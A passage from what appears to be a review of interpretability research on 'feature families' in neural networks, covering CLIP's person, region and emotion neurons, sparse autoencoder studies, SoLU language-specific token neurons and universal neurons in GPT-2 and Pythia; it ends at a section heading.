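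The template also works less well for negative activations. The Trump neuron's most negative activations were for musicians such as Nicki Minaj, the video game Fortnite, civil rights activists and rainbow flags. The researchers confirmed part of this with twenty further images from searches for "black rights" and "gay rights", which reliably gave activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The template gives no way to predict the corresponding images for the Jesus Christ neuron.

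One experiment came close to testing equivariance. The researchers searched for photographs of eleven people, including Trump, Barack Obama and Steve Jobs, giving a speech at a microphone. This changed the person while keeping the setting similar, much as rotating a photograph changes only the angle. However, they reported only the Trump neuron's activations. Recording other person neurons on the same photographs would have shown whether activity moves from one neuron to another as the person changes.

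The family also includes neurons for only a few people. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model the researchers examined. They thought that which people got neurons was partly random but also depended on how often someone appeared in the data and how strongly others reacted to them. The data dates from 2019, and they suspected that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too. CLIP uses combinations of neurons to represent the vast majority of people it can recognise. For example, the Trump neuron partly represents Pence.

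### Region neurons

Region neurons respond to a place's name, architecture, clothing, wildlife and well-known people. Many also fire for that place on a world map, even if the map has no labels. They range in scale from a neuron for the Northern Hemisphere, which responds to moose and coniferous forest, to one for the US West Coast.

Region neurons are the only one of the three families whose size Goh and colleagues estimated. They looked at the five written words that most strongly activated each neuron. In RN50-x4, all five were explicitly geographic for 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, and the share in other CLIP models was between 2% and 4%. This strict test misses neurons such as one for Canada that responds to "hockey", so they also grouped neurons by how many of their five words were geographic and estimated how many in each group were region neurons. A fairly conservative definition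 gave about 4%, or roughly 100 neurons, and a liberal one gave as much as 8%.

The range is wide because it is unclear which neurons count as region neurons. An entrepreneurship neuron fires weakly for California on a map, and a neuron for cold fires for the Arctic. Other neurons encode stereotypes, such as an immigration neuron that fires for Latin America and a terrorism neuron that fires for the Middle East.

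Location is a more promising parameter than personal identity because positions on a map can be measured. RN50-x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa. The researchers made a map for each neuron, colouring African countries by how strongly their names excited it, and found that the three neurons responded most strongly to different areas. This resembles the experiment on curve detectors, but varies the country instead of the angle.

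The researchers also labelled more than 400 images for the Africa neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while its medium activations mostly related to ethnicity. If region neurons share a template, other region neurons should show the same shift. The researchers examined the other two Africa neurons but felt they lacked the cultural knowledge to understand how the neurons differed.

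### Emotion neurons

CLIP's image encoder has dozens of neurons for emotions and related states. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to words like "joy". A surprise neuron responds to slang such as "OMG!" and to faces that are mostly hidden. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues investigated how the model represents the other emotions.

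The researchers fixed x_text in the formula for the score by giving the text encoder a sentence such as "I feel jealous". W x_text is then a list of weights, one for each image neuron, that shows how much each neuron raises or lowers the match with that sentence. They used a sparse regression to find the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion from the others, and removed some unrelated neurons by hand.

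| Emotion | Combination of image neurons |
|---|---|
| Jealous | success + grumpy |
| Bored | relaxed + grumpy |
| Intimate | soft smile + heart − sick |
| Interested | question mark + heart |
| Inquisitive | question mark + shocked |
| Surprised | celebration + shock |

To check these combinations, they gave the image encoder a blank picture and artificially raised the activation of each combination's top neuron. This increased the score for the corresponding emotion word.

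The combinations make the emotion neurons look more like a set of components than a family with one member for each emotion. Many of the components aren't emotions. For example, a lightning neuron contributes to "powerful", and a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "embarrassed". Someone who had studied the happiness neuron could not have predicted that boredom would be represented by a combination of neurons.

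The weight lists for many emotion words also show some larger-scale structure. When the researchers approximated the lists with two shared factors, these roughly matched valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how excited or calm it is), the standard axes in psychology. Seven factors came close to a well-known list of basic emotion categories, though a group related to affection replaced disgust. But the weight lists start from words in the text encoder, so this structure may reflect language as much as the emotion neurons.

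### Categories or parameterised families

Members of each family share a kind of subject and a way of responding across media, so each family is a category, the weakest of the three senses of "family". Goh and colleagues did not test whether a template fitted to some members predicts the others, or whether the weights into different region neurons follow one pattern.

A simple ImageNet classifier that used only three CLIP neurons per class on average put the right answer among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time. The weights leading out of the neurons connected bird neurons to classes such as magpie and albatross, and dog neurons to dog breeds. These weights show what the neurons are useful for, whereas the weights in InceptionV1 showed how a network builds the members of a family from matching parts.

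There is also weak evidence for regular directions. The researchers rendered words as pictures and found that the "king" and "queen" arithmetic sometimes worked on the resulting activations if they ignored neurons sensitive to spelling, but they didn't report how often it worked.

The main evidence that these families reflect real organisation is that they recur across models and that their features form hierarchies. Every CLIP model has an Australia neuron and a Trump neuron, and region neurons make up a similar share of each model. An experimental version of CLIP with a different training objective had similar features. Neurons resembling CLIP's also appeared in Softmax Linear Unit models, language models that Anthropic designed to make single neurons easier to interpret. CLIP's neurons also fell into an approximate version of ImageNet's class hierarchy, although the model never trained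 on those labels.

Recurrence across models is weak evidence for a template, because any subject that appears often in captions could get a neuron in every model. Nesting among the region neurons is more informative. The general United States neuron usually doesn't fire for the names of American cities, which instead activate narrower neurons such as the one for the West Coast. In models without a UK neuron, the Europe neuron seems to respond to the UK. The neurons apparently cover some parts of the map more finely than others, just as the curve detectors are unevenly spaced around the circle. The pattern isn't consistent, since the Europe neuron does fire for European cities. Even so, regions are the best candidate for a parameterised family in CLIP.

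### Countries and smiles in sparse autoencoders

Later researchers used SAEs to find similar features in CLIP. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained one with 24,576 latents on a version of CLIP with a vision transformer as its image encoder. One latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports latents for Ireland and Germany, and one for smiles that responds to both images and text.

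Stevens and colleagues also searched DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions. The closest match to the Brazil latent fired on Brazilian images, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly were of lamps. This suggests but does not establish that country features depend on learning from captions, because the researchers found the features by manual inspection and did not count how many countries have a latent in CLIP or how many lack one in DINOv2.

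In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final outputs of CLIP and three similar models, mixing outputs for images and captions. Almost all the latents fired only for images or only for captions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of multimodal neurons. The original CLIP study used "multimodal" for neurons that responded to photographs, drawings and images of written names, and a latent that fires only for images could still respond to all three.

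The separation may also come partly from the SAE. Many latents had directions that barely distinguished images from captions. An SAE keeps only the strongest latents for each input, so a small difference between images and captions can make a latent fire for only one of them. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many pairs of latents, one for images and one for captions, that had similar directions and tended to fire on matching inputs. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) enforces sparsity while CLIP itself trains, which produces features that respond to both images and captions.

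Rare subjects are a further problem when looking for families of people or countries. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same model from different random starting points, the 512 most active latents matched well, with an average similarity of 0.92, but the average across all 4,096 latents was only 0.16. The unstable latents included sensible but rare concepts, such as yaks. Most individual people and countries are also rare in everyday photographs, so a gap in such a family may be only weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

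### Images inside language models

Vision-language models add an image encoder to a language model so that it can process images as well as text. In the standard design, the language model learns from text first, so it may reuse features from text when it processes images.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, connected to an image encoder trained only on images. The single linear layer connecting them was the only part trained on images with captions. Its outputs matched the content of the images no better than random vectors did, so any translation into words had to happen inside GPT-J.

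The researchers looked for the neurons responsible by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the score for a word in the caption, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to that word. They then used each neuron's output weights to identify the words it promotes. One neuron fired on the parts of images that showed horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". In 12 categories of object, the neurons' activity outlined the object better than the activity of random neurons from the same layers.

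Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Switching off 6,400 random neurons had little effect. The score estimates the effect of switching off a neuron, so this result mostly confirms that the estimate works. The match between image regions and the words the neurons promote is better evidence that neurons from a text-only model can serve as detectors for images.

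SAE latents can also respond to the same concept in text and images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet using only text, and some of the latents, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to images too. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the latents most active for an image class with those most active for its name in the open model LLaVA 1.5. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes examined, though the paper describes this part of the work as preliminary.

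Many features are not shared between images and text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorted about 352,000 neurons by what they respond to. With a probability above 80%, 5.5% were multimodal, 14.2% were text neurons and 5.4% were visual neurons. Most neurons did not fall clearly into any type. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on five layers of LLaVA-Next and found that its representations of images and text were largely separate but became more shared in deeper layers.

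*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about ordinary SAEs in the more recent Qwen2.5-VL. Latents were much less consistent in what they responded to in images than in text, scoring 0.492 against 0.869 in one layer. For example, a latent for a park bench might also fire on the grass. Encouraging each latent to cover one coherent region of an image improved the agreement between its visual and textual meanings by about 3% on average.

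These studies examine whether a feature is the same in two media, but none tests whether the features for horses, dogs and cows are versions of one template.

### Predicting a sixth emotion from five

Researchers have come closer to that standard in testing emotions. In language models, they usually study emotion vectors, which they calculate by averaging the activations for many texts about an emotion and subtracting a baseline. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 such vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the main axes were valence and arousal, as in the CLIP atlas. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) found that emotions form a circle on the same two axes. That study fitted its axes to the model's ratings of emotion words, so the circle partly reflects how the model rates emotions in text.

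In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three vision-language models, using stories and, separately, four collections of pictures. The story and picture vectors for the same emotion were only slightly aligned, with cosine similarities between 0.15 and 0.31. They then fitted a rotation that mapped five story vectors towards their picture counterparts, and applied it to the sixth story vector to predict its counterpart. For three of the picture collections, the predicted vector had a similarity of 0.29 to 0.53 with the real one, and all 27 comparisons exceeded a permutation-based threshold. For the fourth, a collection of real faces called RAF-DB, only four of nine comparisons did.

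This has the right form for a test of a family, because it predicts a member that played no part in the fit. But the vectors give the prediction some help. If μₑ is the average activation for emotion e, each vector starts as

dₑ = μₑ − (1/6) Σ μₑ′,

where the sum runs over all six emotions. The six differences therefore add up to zero, and any five of them determine the sixth. A good fit on five could produce some agreement on the sixth for almost any set of categories, so the permutation test is more informative than the raw similarities. Averaging labelled examples will also produce a vector for any category that a researcher chooses, whether or not the model has a separate feature for it.

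The vectors affect the models' behaviour. Adding a picture-derived vector while Qwen3-VL processed a face raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96 and lowered that of the other five by 1.43 on average. Story-derived vectors had similar effects. In LLaVA-Next, however, Rajaram and colleagues had found that text-derived vectors changed the description of an image no more than random vectors did. The two studies used different models and concepts. Rajaram and colleagues also derived their vectors from the names of ImageNet classes, while Xing and colleagues averaged over whole stories. A class name alone may give a poorer estimate of the direction that a model uses for images.

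### Eyes and smiles in SVG code and ASCII art

Pictures can also be given to a language model as text. SVG code describes a drawing by specifying, for example, a circle's centre, radius and colour, while ASCII art builds pictures out of typed characters. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used SAEs to study how Anthropic's models process such pictures, after removing any comments that named the parts. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature fired on the eyes of an SVG face, the eyes of an ASCII face and descriptions of eyes in several languages. In Sonnet 4.5, a more advanced model, they found features for eyes, mouths and noses that each responded to both SVG and ASCII versions.

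These features depend on context. An "@" does not activate the eye feature on its own, but it does when it follows a few characters that suggest the top of a head. In SVG code, the circles for the eyes have to come after the circle for the face to activate the eye feature, because the model reads the code in order. When the researchers moved the curves of a dog's mouth away from its eyes in the code, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar instead.

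The researchers then changed the activity of features while Sonnet 4.5 drew a new face. They mostly changed features that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, and named each feature after its word. Partly suppressing "say smile" straightened the mouth, and suppressing it more strongly turned the smile into a frown. Strengthening "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and strengthening "say wrinkles" added wrinkles.

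Here a simple template makes the new prediction that strengthening a "say X" feature should add X to the drawing. The researchers found the features using ordinary sentences about each concept, so they did not select them for their effect on drawings. This is better evidence for a parameterised family than anyone has published for CLIP's person neurons. However, it comes from a few chosen examples without a success rate, and Tarng and colleagues asked readers to treat it like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

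The eye feature fires for eyes in code, typed pictures and several languages, so neither medium nor language is a family parameter that separates it from other features. By contrast, language can be a parameter for neurons that each respond to one token in one language, because changing the language should silence one neuron and activate another.

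## "Token X in language Y" neurons in Softmax Linear Unit models

Olah's one example of a feature family in language models came from an experiment with a different activation function, the function that computes each neuron's output. Researchers at Anthropic had made almost no progress in understanding the early MLP layers of ordinary language models because so many neurons there were polysemantic. They changed the activation function, hoping more features would line up with single neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported that this worked for some features, and that some neurons in the new models respond to one token in one language.

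### How the Softmax Linear Unit works

Many language models at the time used an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is near 0 for very negative numbers and near 1 for large positive ones, and GeLU applies it to each neuron separately. The Softmax Linear Unit (SoLU) replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which compares each neuron with the rest of the layer:

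SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The fractions exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) add up to 1 across the layer, so a neuron keeps most of its value only if the others are much less active. In a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7, 54.6 and 2.7, which add up to 114.6. The first neuron's fraction is 54.6/114.6, or 0.48, so its output is 4 × 0.48 = 1.9. The second neuron's fraction is 0.024, so its output is 1 × 0.024 = 0.024. The full output is about (1.9, 0.024, 1.9, 0.024), which increases the ratio between the larger and smaller values from 4 to 1 to about 80 to 1.

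SoLU also weakens features that are spread over many neurons. The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature with a neuron to itself keeps 95% of its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons keeps 25%. This encourages training to give features their own neurons.

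SoLU alone made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, a standard operation that subtracts the layer's average activation from each neuron's activation and divides the results by their standard deviation. With the LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

The LayerNorm probably helped partly by letting superposition back in. Suppose a feature is spread over two of the four neurons, with inputs (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks this to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). The LayerNorm then turns it into (1, 1, −1, −1), exactly what it would produce from (37, 37, 0, 0). It cancels any factor that applies to the whole layer, and the softmax's denominator is such a factor, so

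LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

A strongly active neuron still suppresses the weak ones. But when no neuron is strongly active, features spread over many neurons return to full size. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that SoLU models have two tiers of features, one aligned with neurons and one hidden in small activations.

One of the researchers checked for hidden features in a neuron for the words "left" and "right" by sorting about a thousand text examples from across its range of activations. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but it fits the suspicion that the neuron has hidden features. The researchers study activations before the LayerNorm, where these features are easy to miss, so a SoLU layer can look better understood than it is.

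### A blinded comparison of 660 neurons

To measure the improvement, the researchers trained SoLU models and ordinary models at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They drew 60 neurons from each of the ten models, and 60 more from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Three of the researchers judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

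| Model size | Ordinary neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

For the four smaller sizes together, the gap is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the gap is about five neurons out of 60, or roughly one standard error, so SoLU may not have helped at all. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. The control model fell about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so the LayerNorm may account for part of the improvement. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. One of the three judges accepted only about 20% of ordinary neurons, while the other two accepted about 40%.

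Anthropic's researchers later stopped trying to design models in which every neuron has one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic.

They illustrated the reason with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss (the penalty that training is designed to reduce) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model can always narrow the choice to two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. For the same reason,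 a neuron for "die" in German might also fire for something unrelated, even in a model with no superposition.

### "Die", "<" and a German neuron that splits

The evidence for families comes from a more open-ended search through SoLU models with 16 to 64 layers. Many neurons in the early layers seemed to turn tokens into more meaningful units. For example, one fires on "ing" when it follows "Trend", because the model receives "Trending" as two tokens.

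Other early neurons separate different uses of the same token. "Softmax Linear Units" reports three that fire on "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. None fires on the word in the other two languages or in English. "Die" is an article in both German and Afrikaans, so the neurons separate languages even where the word has the same grammatical role.

"Softmax Linear Units" also reports neurons for the character "<" in Python code, in IRC chat logs, and in XML or HTML. The character means "less than" in Python, often precedes a username in IRC logs, and opens a tag in HTML. These neurons suggest a broader template, "token X in context Y", in which a language is one possible context.

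Several neurons in small models seemed to split into more specific ones in larger models. A small model had one neuron for tokens in German text that also occur in English, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular tokens in German, such as "die". A small model also had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger model had neurons for single characters in hexadecimal, such as "3". The researchers trained these models separately, so "splitting" describes a resemblance between neurons in different models, not an observed process. If the pattern is real, the number of members in a family depends partly on model size.

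From these examples, Elhage and colleagues suggested that "token X in language Y" neurons could be thought of as a family with two parameters, X and Y. They added that this might be a starting point for studying "an abstract kind of equivariance in language models, such as equivariance to language". They noted that symmetries in vision can make circuits up to 50 times simpler to understand.

"Softmax Linear Units" reports that "a significant number" of early neurons had the form "token X in language Y", but doesn't give a count or a share of the layer. It also includes too few examples to test whether the neurons vary regularly by token and language. The three "die" neurons cover only one token in a few languages. Testing whether German and Dutch neurons differ in the same way across tokens would require a neuron in each language for at least one other token. The paper doesn't report such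 a pair or compare the neurons' weights.

In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could check what a neuron does by reading its effect on the next token directly from the weights. One neuron fired on base64, a way of encoding data as random-looking letters and digits. As expected, its weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words. This check is much less informative for the "die" neurons, because they are in early layers and can influence the output through all the layers above. Elhage and colleagues said they had not investigated the family pattern in detail and were not highly confident in their theories of most neurons.

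### Interpretability illusions

Part of their caution came from a known problem with judging a neuron by the text that activates it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described neurons in BERT, a Google language model, that seem to represent one simple concept until someone tries a different collection of text. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences about events on particular dates, and in novels, to sentences about people taking something out of a pocket or bag.

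To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in activation space. For each neuron, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation was that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest sentences in almost any direction will have something in common, and that each collection occupies its own region of the space.

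This result applies less directly to SoLU neurons. The "neurons" in the BERT study are coordinates of the model's final hidden state. Nothing in a transformer's design makes those axes special, so random directions unsurprisingly did just as well. MLP neurons do have special axes because a nonlinear function is applied to them, but looking only at their strongest activations can still be misleading.

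*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in Pythia 70M, a small open language model, that fires on a large variety of unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". Its strongest activations make it look like a member of the language family. Of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 were on the token "he" in German words starting with "Schönhe". A researcher who looked only at those 20, and not at a wider sample, could easily have labelled the neuron "'he' in German".

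After publishing the SoLU results, Elhage and colleagues warned that top examples show only whether a neuron has a single meaning when it is strongly active. They had hoped that this would also be informative about its weaker activations, but further experiments made them less optimistic, particularly for models that, like SoLU models, are designed to have clean strong activations. SoLU's 25-point improvement may therefore overstate how many of the neurons have a single meaning.

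The label "'die' in German" is easier to check than most because it is more precise. The published examples show that the neurons separate the languages, but they don't include error rates for a large multilingual sample.

### Why a model might give each combination its own neuron

Suppose a model represents 1,000 tokens in 20 languages. A conjunctive code uses one feature for each combination, or 20,000 in all. A factored code uses one feature for each token and one for each language, which makes 1,020. Pythia 70M has only about 12,000 MLP neurons, too few for each combination to have its own. Pythia 6.9B has about 524,000, so giving each combination its own neuron would use roughly 4% of them.

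A neuron can easily compute a combination from a factored code. Let t be 1 if the token is "die" and 0 otherwise, and let l be 1 if the text is German and 0 otherwise. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(t + l − 1) is positive only if both conditions hold:

| | German text (l = 1) | Other text (l = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| "die" (t = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Another token (t = 0) | 0 | 0 |

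A model without such neurons would have to add separate effects of the token and the language. If c is a possible next token, its score would be

s(c) = a(t, c) + b(l, c),

where t is now the current token and l the language. Changing the text from English to German would then change the score of c by b(German, c) − b(English, c), whatever the current token is. But "die" changes from a verb to an article, while "in" keeps its meaning, so the best change should differ between them.

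Adding separate effects for the token and the language can partly predict what follows "die". The token's effect could raise the scores of both German nouns and English words that often follow the verb, and the language's effect could lower the scores of words from the wrong language. This fails for next tokens that the languages share, such as names, numbers, punctuation and parts of words, because changing the text from English to German would have to change the score of "in" relative to a full stop by the same amount after every token.

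A language-specific neuron is therefore most useful for a token that is used differently in different languages. "Frau" seldom occurs outside German, so a neuron for "Frau" in German would add little to one for "Frau" alone. If models learn these neurons because they are useful, the neurons should be common for ambiguous tokens and rare for others. "Die" fits this prediction, but it is also the kind of word researchers would be likely to notice.

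The combinations also don't each need their own neuron, because they are rarely active together and so are well suited to superposition. Gurnee and colleagues made this argument about phrases such as "social security". They found three polysemantic neurons that each responded to this phrase and to many unrelated ones. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the sample. An ordinary model could represent "die" in German in the same way, without having a recognisable neuron for it. SoLU might therefore have exposed a family that was already typical of language models, or encouraged the models to form one.

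### A German neuron that controls other features

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) shows a language feature and token features working together in an ordinary model, Pythia 70M. One neuron in the model fires on German text and separates it from English with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers held this neuron at its average value for English text, the model's loss on German text rose by more than 10%.

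The German neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens, an additive effect like b(l, c). It also affects later layers, which recognise and continue common three-token German sequences only if the neuron is active. For 189 of these sequences, removing the neuron's signal more than doubled the typical loss. ReLU(t + l − 1) describes this dependence on both language and tokens, although Quirke and colleagues note that the sequence features don't line up with single neurons. The model seems to have a factored code for German that feeds into a conjunctive one. The researchers chose sequences that depend on the German neuron, so the result doesn't show how common such features are.

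Pythia 70M learned the German sequences early in training, at about the same time as the German neuron, and at first predicted them without using the neuron. It gradually came to depend on the neuron, but its predictions of the sequences didn't visibly improve. This complicates the idea that a model forms combinations because it needs them to predict the next token. Quirke and colleagues speculated that the dependence reduces interference by keeping the sequence features from firing weakly on text in other languages. Ambiguity may matter more for single tokens such as "die", which could be German or English, than for three German tokens in a row, which usually identify their language.

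### Counts from ordinary models

Surveys of ordinary models have found many neurons for languages (the table's columns) and many for tokens (its rows). Gurnee and colleagues looked for both kinds, among others, in seven Pythia models by training probes to detect more than 100 properties of text from only one or a few neurons. Single neurons were very good at detecting contexts such as French, code in the programming language Go, and US patent documents.

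These context neurons help distinguish different uses of a token. The Go neuron fires on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. It also fires on other tokens in Go, so it represents the Go context as a whole rather than "return" in Go. Switching off a French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Neuron splitting could explain the difference, if more specific French neurons do much of the French processing in the larger model. Duplicate French neurons would explain it equally well.

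In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted the neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond to between one and five tokens regardless of context. They included a neuron if it fired at least 95% of the time that its tokens appeared and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 such neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather".

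More than 80% of these neurons also lowered the score of the tokens that activated them. The neuron for "weather", for example, lowered the score of "weather" and raised the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". The template "fire on word X, then suppress X" therefore predicts when thousands of neurons respond and part of what they do, though not which words they promote. This is stronger evidence for a parameterised family than the SoLU examples, although the family's only parameter is the word.

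The same survey can't measure how many neurons respond to a token in only one language. A neuron for "die" in German would fail the first 95% requirement in any sample with enough English or Dutch uses of the word, so it could exist and still be missing from the list.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked instead for neurons that recur when a model is trained again. They compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, recording every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one version, they found the most similar neuron in each of the others and subtracted the similarity expected from randomly rotated layers. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed their threshold, compared with about 4% in the small model.

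The researchers sorted these universal neurons into families using several hundred automated tests, each measuring how much of a neuron's variation a simple label explains, which avoids the problem of looking only at top examples. The most common family was neurons for a single word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers. Some responded differently to a string of letters when it was a whole word than when it was part of a longer one, which is a simple case of a token in context. Other neurons responded to the previous token, to a position in the text, to a part of speech, or to places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Many fired on all non-English text.

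In one of these families, each neuron responds most strongly to a single letter of the alphabet and more weakly to tokens that begin with that letter. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters. Unlike with the "die" neurons, the number of possible variants is known, and so is the share that was found. The true share could be higher, since neurons for the other eight letters may exist in some versions of the model without meeting the threshold for universality.

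*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that switching off the universal neurons significantly worsens the model's predictions. These neurons appear early in training, and more than 80% of them remain universal from one checkpoint to the next. But most neurons are not universal, and these studies don't estimate what share of all neurons belongs to families.

### Groups of neurons

More recent studies look for small groups of neurons that perform a task together. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far less efficient than SAE latents, partly because they used the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons' activations. Switching to activations made the groups about 100 times smaller.

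Researchers have also returned to designing models with readable neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a model designed for sparse neuron activity, and traces one prediction of the word "eat" to 11 neurons. Some respond to the tokens "for", "something" and "to", others respond to a character's hunger, and others promote "eat". In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12. This suggests that such designs can still be useful, even if training won't make every neuron readable, as Bricken and colleagues argued.

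In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons without choosing the tasks first. They ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, estimated which neurons influenced each prediction most, and grouped neurons that were often influential together. They tested each group on new prompts. Removing the group had to change the prediction, and keeping the group while removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers had to preserve the prediction.

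One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing all six greatly changed the model's predictions, but in a further test on 100 prompts, removing any one of them made almost no difference. A researcher testing a language family might therefore switch off a single neuron for "die" in German and see no effect, even if the neuron belongs to the family, because others could make up for it. Other groups are less redundant, such as one that copies names from earlier in the text, where removing a single neuron disrupted the prediction.

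Some of the groups look like members of families. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the groups, and it labelled 19.5% as adjusting the probability of particular tokens, mostly by suppressing them. For example, removing a group of two neurons raised the probability of "fractions" in one sentence from 21% to 74%. "Suppress token X" is a simple template, and researchers could test whether the groups suppress different tokens in the same way. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

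Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The method may have missed many groups, so the true percentage could be higher. The prompts came mainly from English text and mathematics, so they are poorly suited to finding separate groups for "die" in German and Dutch.

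## Families found by sparse dictionaries in language models

SoLU may change which features a model learns as well as making them easier to see. A sparse autoencoder can't have this effect, because researchers train it on a finished model. If x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations x, and hᵢ is the activation of latent i, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ,

where every direction has length 1 and no hᵢ is negative. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

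A latent's direction can run across many neurons, so a dictionary can separate features that share neurons. Bricken and colleagues showed this in a language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is most strongly active. The latent's direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic.

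A family whose members vary by language is especially easy to miss when researchers examine single neurons, because the members are seldom active together and can share neurons.

Dictionaries also help with misleading top examples. In a blinded comparison, one of the researchers scored neurons and latents on examples from their whole range of activations. The median score was 0 out of 14 for neurons and 12 for latents.

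### "The" in more than a hundred contexts

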